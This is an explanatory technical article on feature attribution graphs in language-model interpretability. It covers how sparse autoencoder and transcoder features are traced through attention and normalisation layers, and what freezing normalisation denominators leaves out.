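# Feature attribution graphs: tracing sparse autoencoder and transcoder features through normalisation layers to a model's output

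## What does a feature attribution graph show, and which parts of a model does it pass through?

A feature attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output from one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are learned directions in the model's internal activations that are active on few inputs and often have a describable meaning, such as "the word *digital*" or "inside an acronym". Each arrow, or edge, has a number that gives a feature's contribution to a later feature or to the model's score for the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that a person can understand, use these graphs to form hypotheses about how a model works. They then test those hypotheses by changing features inside the model.

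The graphs add up contributions as though the model were linear, but transformers, the architecture of most current language models, contain several nonlinear steps. One is the normalisation layer, which rescales an activation vector by a quantity that depends on the whole vector.

### The acronym graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic illustrate their method with an invented organisation, whose acronym a model is very unlikely to have memorised. They gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG".

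Three main paths run through the graph, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word have positive arrows to features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These have positive arrows to a group labelled "say DAG", which raises the score of the output "DAG". Some arrows run straight from a word's features to the output. Features for being inside an acronym, and for the "N" at the start of one, also promote "DAG". The boxes in the simplified drawing stand for groups of features. For instance, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt.

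An arrow from the "Digital" features to a letter feature shows how much the "Digital" features added to the letter feature's input, with certain parts of the calculation fixed at their values on this prompt. This amount is the source's activation times a linear weight. Besides features, the full graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens (words or word fragments), for the possible outputs, and for errors, which are the parts of the activations that the learned features fail to rebuild. "National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model's attention goes, which their graph does not explain.

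To test the graph, they flipped the sign of the features for one word at a time. The matching first-letter features weakened, and a "say DA_" group weakened when they flipped either "Digital" or "Analytics". They kept attention fixed during these tests, as in the graph, so the tests could not reveal effects that run through attention. The example is also favourable. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

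### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer at one token position as

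$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l}),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. (Some models, such as the Pythia family, run the two blocks side by side, but the outputs still add.)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as the central object of the architecture. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every earlier block. A contribution stays in the stream until a later block adds something that cancels it.

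Attribution depends on this sum. Suppose the stream is $x = a + b + c$, and some later part of the model takes its dot product with a fixed vector $v$. Then $v \cdot x = v \cdot a + v \cdot b + v \cdot c$, and each term is the exact contribution of one source. The rest of the architecture matters for these graphs mainly because it can preserve or break this property.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It therefore makes sense to look for meaning in directions in the stream rather than in single entries of the vector.

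### Attention, the MLP and the logits

An attention head moves information between token positions. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\text{Attn}^{h}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The attention pattern $A^h$ determines which positions the head reads from. For each position $i$, it assigns the current and earlier positions non-negative weights that sum to one. The head computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$ to get a score, then applying a softmax, which turns the scores into proportions. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}^h$ determines which directions the head reads from the stream at position $j$ and in which directions it writes them at position $i$.

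An attention head is linear in the residual stream only when its attention pattern is held fixed, because the pattern also depends on the stream. Each position's contribution is then a matrix times the stream vector at that position, scaled by the attention weight. In the acronym graph, the "Digital" features influence letter features at the end of the prompt in this way, through the output-value matrices of heads whose patterns link the two positions.

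The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The function $g$ acts on each neuron's input separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron then adds its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, scaled by its activation. Attribution is difficult because of $g$, which means that no fixed matrix describes how the MLP's input affects its output. A contribution that would switch a neuron on in one context may do nothing in another, where other contributions keep the neuron's input far below zero.

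After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream vector at the final position into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit for "DAG" is the dot product of one row of $W_U$ with the vector at that position. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) expand this product into a sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP and the embedding. Their expansion leaves out the normalisation layer that most models place just before the unembedding. With that layer included, the logit splits into such a sum only if the layer's divisor is treated as a constant.

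### Normalisation layers

Normalisation brings activations to a standard size, which makes deep networks easier to train. The older form is LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_{k} x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k}(x_k-\mu)^2}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, the same for every input. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

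$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{k} x_k^2}.$$

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) reported that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm on a range of tasks, with running time 7% to 64% lower depending on the model. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In practice, programmers add a tiny constant under the square root in RMSNorm's formula to prevent division by zero.

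Most of LayerNorm is linear. Subtracting the mean removes the component of $x$ along the vector of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, which is the same as multiplying $x$ by the matrix $C = I - \frac1d \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Applying the gain multiplies by the diagonal matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)$, and the bias adds a constant. Since $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the centred vector $Cx$, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to $Cx$, plus the bias. The only nonlinear step in either is dividing by the normalisation denominator, which is $\sigma$ in LayerNorm and $\text{RMS}(x)$ in RMSNorm.

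For example, the contributions $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$ sum to $(3, 4)$, which has a root mean square of about 3.54. RMSNorm with every gain equal to one divides the sum by this number and outputs roughly $(0.85, 1.13)$. If $a$ and $b$ go through the layer separately, the results are roughly $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, which do not add up to the true output. Dividing both by the full vector's root mean square instead gives roughly $(0.85, 0)$ and $(0, 1.13)$, which add up to it exactly.

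Because everything except the division is linear, it can merge with the next matrix. If a block begins by multiplying the normalised vector by $W$ and adding $b$, then

$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, W' x + b', \qquad W' = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C, \qquad b' = W\beta + b.$$

For RMSNorm, $W'$ is $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$. It depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Ferrando and colleagues also include $1/\sigma$ in the merged matrix, so their matrix is valid only for one token position in one prompt.

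The leftover factor $1/\sigma(x)$ is a single number for each normalisation layer and token position. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a variable reweighting of the paths that run through the layer. All contributions that a block reads at one position are scaled by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Paths that cross different normalisation layers are harder to compare because they are scaled by different factors. Batch normalisation would avoid this problem, since at inference it divides by fixed estimates that can be merged entirely into the weights. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it might be worth trying to train transformers with it for that reason.

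The placement of the normalisation layer also matters. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every addition, $\text{LN}(x + f(x))$, where $f$ is an attention or MLP block. Most current models use pre-norm placement, $x + f(\text{LN}(x))$, though some recent ones also normalise what a block writes. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that the original arrangement has large gradients near the output at the start of training, so it needs a careful warm-up with small steps. Pre-norm models can do without one. Pre-norm also helps attribution as a side effect, because the division happens on the branch that leads into each block and the stream remains a plain sum from the embedding to the last layer. A final normalisation layer comes before the unembedding, so even a contribution that goes straight to a logit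 is divided by that layer's denominator.

### Why not use neurons as the nodes?

Neurons are a natural choice of unit for such a graph, but many are hard to interpret. The function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages meaningful quantities to align with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues noted this as a reason for optimism in 2021, but still found neurons much harder to form hypotheses about than attention heads. The exceptions were about 5% of the way into the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

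That view of neurons is now disputed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier set weak neuron activations to zero and compared the neurons with learned features. The learned features did clearly better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability ratings. Both findings can be true, since a circuit may need few neurons even when each neuron is hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues also note that their graph method still gives useful insight when run on neurons.

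### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few features. With ReLU as its threshold rule, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Features usually far outnumber the coordinates of $x$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, the direction the feature reads. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives the preactivation, and the ReLU turns this into the activation $z_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, the direction the feature writes. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation that pushes most features to zero on any given input.

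A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$. The error term therefore becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output. Transcoder features do not seem to be harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

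An SAE reconstructs an activation but leaves the model's computation unchanged, so a graph that links an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it must still pass through the MLP itself. Since SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, that path may involve more neurons than anyone could examine. A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with its own features, leaving each feature's threshold as the only nonlinear step in the MLP. The path from one feature's decoder vector to a later feature's encoder vector then passes only through the residual stream, attention and normalisation.

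Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output of that layer. JumpReLU returns a preactivation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared error over all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

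The extra decoders shorten graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an ordinary transcoder at every layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model builds up the concept step by step.

Replacing MLPs with features also reduces accuracy. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. With all the MLPs replaced, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest predictions. To graph a single prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error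 term and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model produced. The resulting local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. It would do so even with a poorly trained transcoder, because the error terms are defined to make up any difference.

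## How is one feature's contribution to another feature or to an output computed?

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues, in their transcoder paper, and Ge, Zhu and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, introduced the calculation of an edge. Both groups replaced a small language model's MLPs with transcoders and treated its attention patterns as constants. Ameisen and colleagues later extended the calculation to cross-layer transcoders.

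### Two features at one token position

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, both at the same token. The source adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation $a_s$, to the residual stream, and the target's encoder vector reads what the MLP of its layer receives. Without normalisation, the source's contribution to the target's preactivation would be

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\,(\text{enc}_t \cdot \text{dec}_s).$$

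This is the basic formula in both papers. It is useful because the dot product depends only on trained weights, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

In a real transformer, a normalisation layer lies between the stream and the MLP. With $C$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean, $\gamma$ for the gain and $\sigma$ for the denominator, LayerNorm is

$$\text{LN}(x) = N x + \beta, \qquad N = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C .$$

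Freezing $\sigma$ at the value it took on the prompt turns $N$ into an ordinary matrix. The edge becomes

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\;\text{enc}_t^{\top}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,\text{dec}_s ,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the denominator of the layer in front of the target's MLP. For RMSNorm, $C$ drops out. Everything after $a_s$ is the virtual weight. It now depends on the prompt, but only through $1/\sigma_t$, which is always positive. For two features at one position, then, the prompt can stretch or shrink this direct connection but can never flip its sign.

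A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the stream in front of the target is $(3, 4)$, where feature A wrote $(3, 0)$ and feature B wrote $(0, 4)$. The normalisation layer divides by the vector's length, 5, and has gains of one. The target has the encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$ and no bias. Then

$$E_A = \frac{(3,0)\cdot(1,\,0.5)}{5} = 0.6, \qquad E_B = \frac{(0,4)\cdot(1,\,0.5)}{5} = 0.4 .$$

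Running the layer on the whole vector gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of this with the encoder vector is 1.0, the sum of the two edges. B's vector is larger, but B contributes less because the encoder gives the second coordinate half the weight of the first. If A has the decoder vector $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 3, its virtual weight is 0.2.

RMSNorm would divide by the root mean square, about 3.54, instead of the length. The length is $\sqrt d$ times the root mean square, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and this factor is constant for a given model. Using RMSNorm here would multiply both edges by $\sqrt 2$ and leave their ratio unchanged.

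### LayerNorm in the two original papers

Dunefsky and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their main formulas. In an appendix, they treat each LayerNorm as multiplication by a single constant, which they estimate from the lengths of the activation vector before and after it. They describe this constant as the length before divided by the length after, but carrying a contribution forward requires the inverse. In the example above, A's contribution has to shrink from 3 to 0.6, a factor of 1/5, not 5. A single constant also cannot represent the subtraction of the mean or gains that differ between coordinates, so it is exact only if the neighbouring weights have already absorbed both.

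Ge and colleagues give a more general rule. Many nonlinear functions have the form $f(x) = W(x)\,x + b$, where the matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input. If $x$ is a sum of parts $v_i$, they compute $W(x)$ from the whole $x$, hold it constant, and assign each part the contribution $W(x)\,v_i$. The bias $b$ contributes its own value. LayerNorm fits this form with $W(x) = N$, and the rule gives the same edge as the formula above.

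They caution that such a contribution is "nothing but trivial" unless one also explains how the parts of the input affect $W(x)$, or shows that $W(x)$ hardly varies. For attention, they explain this effect by decomposing the attention scores into pairs of features. Their appendix does neither for LayerNorm, so the paper's claim to have a strictly linear graph without any linear approximation holds only if LayerNorm's denominators are treated as constants.

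The two groups also attach their transcoders at different points. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders take the MLP's input after LayerNorm. Ge and colleagues' transcoders take the residual stream before LayerNorm, but rescale each input to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, where 768 is the width of GPT-2 Small, the model they studied. This rescaling is equivalent to RMSNorm without gains, so the edge includes a denominator here too.

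### A path through an attention head

The "Digital" features in the acronym graph reach the end of the prompt through attention. Let the source be at position $j$ and the target at position $i$. Through a single head $h$ in a layer between them, the contribution is

$$E^{h}_{s\to t} = a_s\; A^h_{ij}\;\text{enc}_t^{\top}\, N_i\, W_{OV}^h\, N_j\,\text{dec}_s .$$

The factors, read from right to left, follow the order of operations in the model. The source adds its decoder vector to the residual stream at position $j$. The normalisation layer before the attention block rescales this vector ($N_j$), the head's output-value matrix transforms it, and the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ scales the result, which the head adds to the stream at position $i$. The normalisation layer before the target's MLP then rescales it ($N_i$), and the last step is a dot product with the target's encoder vector. The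 path crosses two normalisation layers, so the edge contains two frozen denominators.

Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the same product can also be computed backwards from the target. Leaving normalisation aside, multiplying the target's encoder vector by the transpose of $W_{OV}^h$ and by the attention weight gives a direction in the stream at position $j$. The dot product of this direction with anything written there is that item's contribution through the head, so the same vector can be used for every possible source at that position.

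Ge and colleagues trace the contributions to a target feature that is active inside square brackets. The target comes from a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of an early attention layer, because their graphs give attention outputs their own features. On the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104.1% of the target's activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of these contributions came through one attention head. Shares can exceed 100% because other edges are negative. The inner bracket closes before the "3", where a feature for "]" reduces the target's activation through the same head. A target can therefore be barely active even when one of its incoming edges is large.

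### All paths at once

A contribution can pass through more than one attention head. At each attention block between source and target, it can go through any one of the heads or bypass the block along the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, three attention blocks allow $13^3 = 2{,}197$ combinations, not counting the different token positions a path can visit.

With the patterns and denominators frozen, every step is a fixed matrix: the identity $I$ for a bypass, and $A^h_{ij}\,W_{OV}^h N_j$ for a head that moves information from position $j$ to position $i$. Multiplying the matrices along one path $p$ gives a matrix $\pi_p$. Ameisen and colleagues add these up to get the total linear map from one point in the stream to another:

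$$J = \sum_{p} \pi_p .$$

Their expansion writes an attention step as the attention weight times the output-value matrix, but does not write out the normalisation factor, which is also part of that step.

$J$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later stream vector with respect to the earlier one, in a model where the nonlinear parts are constants. If $J$ also includes the normalisation layer in front of the target, the edge takes a compact form:

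$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \text{enc}_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\;\text{dec}_s^{\,\ell} .$$

The sum runs over the layers a cross-layer feature writes to, from its own layer $\ell_s$ to the last layer before the target's layer $\ell_t$. Each write has its own decoder vector and Jacobian $J_\ell$ to the target. An ordinary transcoder writes to only one layer, so its sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this one-term version for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images and text. The weight is the product of the source's decoder vector, the frozen Jacobian and the target's encoder vector.

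Nobody has to list the paths. Software for training neural networks can already compute derivatives by working backwards from an output, and it has a stop-gradient operation that makes it treat a chosen quantity as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues apply this operation in three places:

| Part of the model | Treated as constant | Still passes contributions on |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | the whole output | nothing |
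| Attention | the attention pattern | value and output matrices |
| Normalisation | the denominator | mean subtraction and gain |

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the procedure in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They run the model on the prompt and record its activations, then insert the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the input of the target's MLP. A backward pass carries this vector down through the model, giving a gradient vector at every layer and position. The edge from a source to the target is the dot product of the vector the source wrote and the gradient at the same layer and position. One backward pass gives every edge into one target, so a full graph takes one pass per target. With the number of feature nodes capped at 7,500, a graph took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model they used (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the largest (14 billion).

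The gradient calculation must treat the MLP outputs as constants because an edge should measure only the direct effect of one feature on another. If feature A activates B and B activates C, the graph should have an edge from A to B and another from B to C. Letting the gradient flow back through B's layer would also add A's influence through B to the edge from A to C, counting it twice.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 14B a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model continues with "an". Features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. They have direct edges to the output "an", but they also activate other features that promote "a" or "an". To separate the two routes, Hanna and Ameisen changed the activations of such planning features while freezing all the other features. Across their set of similar prompts, the effects were much weaker than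 when the other features could respond, so the direct edges alone did not explain the choice of article.

### Tokens, errors and logits

The same gradient gives the edges from token embeddings and error nodes, which have no separate activation and direction. For a prompt token, the embedding vector replaces $a_s\,\text{dec}_s$ in the dot product. For an error node, we use the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes can have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how the missing part affects later features but not what caused it.

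When the target is an output token $y$, a row of the unembedding matrix takes the place of the encoder vector. Hanna and Ameisen first subtract the average of all the rows. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a source matters only if it raises one token's logit relative to the others. With $u_y$ for the token's row and $\bar u$ for the average row, the edge is

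$$E_{s\to y} = \frac{a_s}{\sigma_{\text{final}}}\,(u_y - \bar u)^{\top}\,\text{diag}(\gamma_{\text{final}})\,C\,J\,\text{dec}_s ,$$

where $J$ now runs to the end of the last layer, and $\sigma_{\text{final}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{final}}$ are the denominator and gain of the normalisation layer in front of the unembedding. (For a cross-layer feature, the sum over layers applies here as well.) Keeping only the bypass path, $J = I$, gives direct logit attribution, an older technique that measures what a component adds to a logit through the residual stream alone. The graph's edge also includes routes through attention heads. For this reason the "Digital" features in the acronym graph can have an edge straight to "DAG" although they sit at a different position.

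A model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so a graph includes only a few. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts other functions of the logits as targets. If the target is the difference between two logits, the edges show what made one token more likely than the other.

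### Why the contributions add up

The stream in front of a target is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, this means the embeddings, the scaled decoder vectors of the active features, the error terms, the attention outputs and some bias vectors. Each attention output is in turn a fixed linear function of earlier stream vectors, plus a constant, so it splits into the same ingredients. Continuing until no attention output is left, and then applying the target's normalisation matrix and encoder vector, gives

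$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{s} E_{s\to t} .$$

Here $h_t$ is the target's preactivation, the sum runs over all earlier features, error nodes and token embeddings, and $b_t$ is the total contribution from biases.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives this derivation in full for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images by removing noise in four steps. The derivation recalculates the mean in each LayerNorm and freezes only the denominator. The constant $b_t$ then contains the target's encoder bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, the biases inside the attention blocks, the shifts that follow each LayerNorm, and a small correction for rounding in the attention calculation. Every term except the encoder bias first passes through the same frozen matrices as any other contribution.

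Papers handle biases differently, and the choice is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Dunefsky and colleagues make bias vectors separate nodes with no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues write their encoder without a bias and describe the preactivation as the sum of its incoming edges. Mazur and colleagues chose to leave the decoder biases out of the error nodes, so that an error node measures only what the transcoder failed to learn.

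The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, which equals its activation when the feature is active under a ReLU or JumpReLU rule. An inactive feature has an activation of zero, but its edges still add up to the preactivation and can reveal what kept it low.

The identity is exact on the prompt itself, even though the method treats nonlinear functions as linear. Leaving gains and centring aside, a normalisation layer returns $x/\sigma(x)$ and the frozen layer returns $x/\sigma_0$, where $\sigma_0$ is the value of $\sigma$ on this prompt, so the two results are the same for this $x$. Freezing the attention pattern also changes nothing on this prompt, and the error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss.

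Computer arithmetic adds small deviations. Mazur and colleagues replaced the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1[schnell] with their frozen version at one denoising step at a time. For 512 prompts, they compared the final output, before its conversion into pixels, with the original model's. The mean cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.985 when they replaced the blocks at the first step and 1.000 at the last. They attribute the gap to rounding errors, which later steps can amplify. In practice, a graph also leaves out edges below some threshold, so the sum of the remaining edges falls short of the preactivation. Mazur and colleagues use the size of this shortfall to measure how complete a graph is.

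### Influence over several steps

Edges describe one step. To find what a node contributes to an output over every route through the graph, Ge and colleagues multiply its activation by the derivative of the output's value:

$$\text{attr}_{v\to t} = a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v} .$$

This derivative also passes through the features in between, unlike the derivative used for a single edge. An active feature leaves it unchanged because a ReLU has a slope of one above zero, and an inactive feature blocks it.

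They prove that the attribution scores of all nodes without incoming edges add up to the value of the output node. The proof applies the sum identity repeatedly. The output equals the sum of its incoming edges, and each source feature equals the sum of its own incoming edges, so each feature can be replaced by its sum until only token embeddings, position embeddings and error terms remain. Their theorem has no bias terms, but a bias can be added as another node without inputs. Adding up the scores of every node in the graph would not give the output value, because it would count the same influence again at each node it passes through.

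Their method for finding the important part of a graph, Hierarchical Attribution, builds on this result. It deletes a node during the backward pass, as soon as the node scores below a threshold, and passes no gradient back through it. Earlier nodes therefore get no credit for influence that runs through a deleted node. The usual approach completes one backward pass and scores every node before deleting those below the threshold.

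The bracket example suggests why the order matters. An opening-bracket feature that supplies 314% of a weak target's activation can score higher than the target, even if the target is its only route to the output. The usual approach could then delete the target and keep the source, leaving the source with no connection to the output. Ge and colleagues compared the two methods at 30 thresholds on 20 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the model should predict "Mary". Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the logit for the same number of remaining nodes.

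Their algorithm compares signed scores with a positive threshold, so it also deletes every node whose overall effect on the output is negative. The resulting graph can show what promoted an answer but not what held it back. A feature also gets no credit for suppressing a competitor of the answer, because the algorithm has already deleted the competitor and sends no gradient back through it.

Ge and colleagues present the theorem as a way to measure the causal effect of a subgraph without intervening on the model. Interventions can mislead because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a removed component. But their sum gives the effect inside the linear graph, assuming every remaining feature stays active after the deletions. Rerunning the real model without the deleted features could change the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the set of active features.

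### Changed inputs

The sum identity is a weak test of a graph, because any way of splitting the stream satisfies it. The vector $(3, 4)$ is $(3, 0) + (0, 4)$, but also $(1, 1) + (2, 3)$. The second split gives edges of 0.3 and 0.7, which again add up to 1.0. The quality of the features determines whether the chosen split matches the parts the model uses.

The identity also holds only for the input on which the values were frozen. Each frozen quantity is a function of the stream, so changing a source can alter it. For instance, removing feature B from the example shortens the vector, so A's contribution is no longer 0.6. A change can also shift attention to another token or push a feature across its threshold. A feature that was inactive on the original prompt has no outgoing edges, so the graph doesn't show what it would do if it became active. The error terms would change too, but the graph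 keeps them at their old values.

Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point and so is accurate for small enough changes. The local replacement model matches the value, but it freezes attention patterns and normalisation denominators, so its slopes leave out every effect that runs through them. A transcoder's slopes can also differ from those of the MLP it replaces. The edges can therefore predict the wrong response even to a very small change in a feature.

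## What does holding the normalisation denominator fixed leave out?

A normalisation layer recomputes its denominator whenever the residual stream changes. A source that writes to the stream adds its own amount to a later feature's preactivation and, by changing the size of the stream vector, rescales what every other source adds. An edge records the added amount but leaves out the rescaling.

### The Jacobian of a normalisation layer

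Take RMSNorm, with $x$ for the stream vector at one token position, $d$ for its number of coordinates and $r$ for its root mean square. If $r$ were a constant, the layer's Jacobian would be $\text{diag}(\gamma)/r$. But $r^2 = |x|^2/d$, so $r$ has a derivative of its own:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x} = \frac{x^\top}{d\,r}.$$

The product rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{r} = \frac{I}{r} - \frac{x}{r^2}\cdot\frac{x^\top}{d\,r},$$

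and with the gains included the true and frozen Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{diag}(\gamma)}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{d\,r^2}\right), \qquad J_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{\text{diag}(\gamma)}{r}.$$

Since $d\,r^2 = |x|^2$, the matrix $xx^\top/(d\,r^2)$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along $x$, and the bracket removes that part. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the bracket as a projection that removes the radial component of any perturbation. The output therefore changes when $x$ changes direction, but not when it only gets longer. The frozen Jacobian lacks the projection, so it predicts that making $x$ 1% longer makes the output 1% larger.

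For a single target feature, let $w = \text{diag}(\gamma)\,\text{enc}_t$ and $h = w\cdot x / r$. This $h$ is the target's preactivation without its own bias, which the division does not affect. A small change $\delta$ in the stream then changes it by

$$\Delta h \approx \frac{w\cdot\delta}{r} \;-\; h\,\frac{x\cdot\delta}{|x|^2}.$$

The frozen calculation keeps only $w\cdot\delta/r$. The term it drops depends on the target only through $h$, so it scales $h$ by the same percentage for every target that reads the stream at this point, whether or not the target's encoder vector overlaps with what the source wrote. A graph that included these effects would need an arrow from almost every feature to almost every later feature at the same position.

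The rescaling stays within a token position. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes the Jacobian of RMSNorm for a whole text as a block-diagonal matrix with one block per position, because the layer handles each position separately. On a path through an attention head, a source changes the denominator at its own position and so rescales all of the head's input from that position. The head's output then changes the denominator at the target's position too.

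LayerNorm adds the subtraction of the mean. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, derive its Jacobian step by step. With $z = (x - \mu\mathbf{1})/\sigma$ for the normalised vector, they get

$$J_{\text{LN}} = \frac{\text{diag}(\gamma)}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{1}{d}\,z z^\top\right).$$

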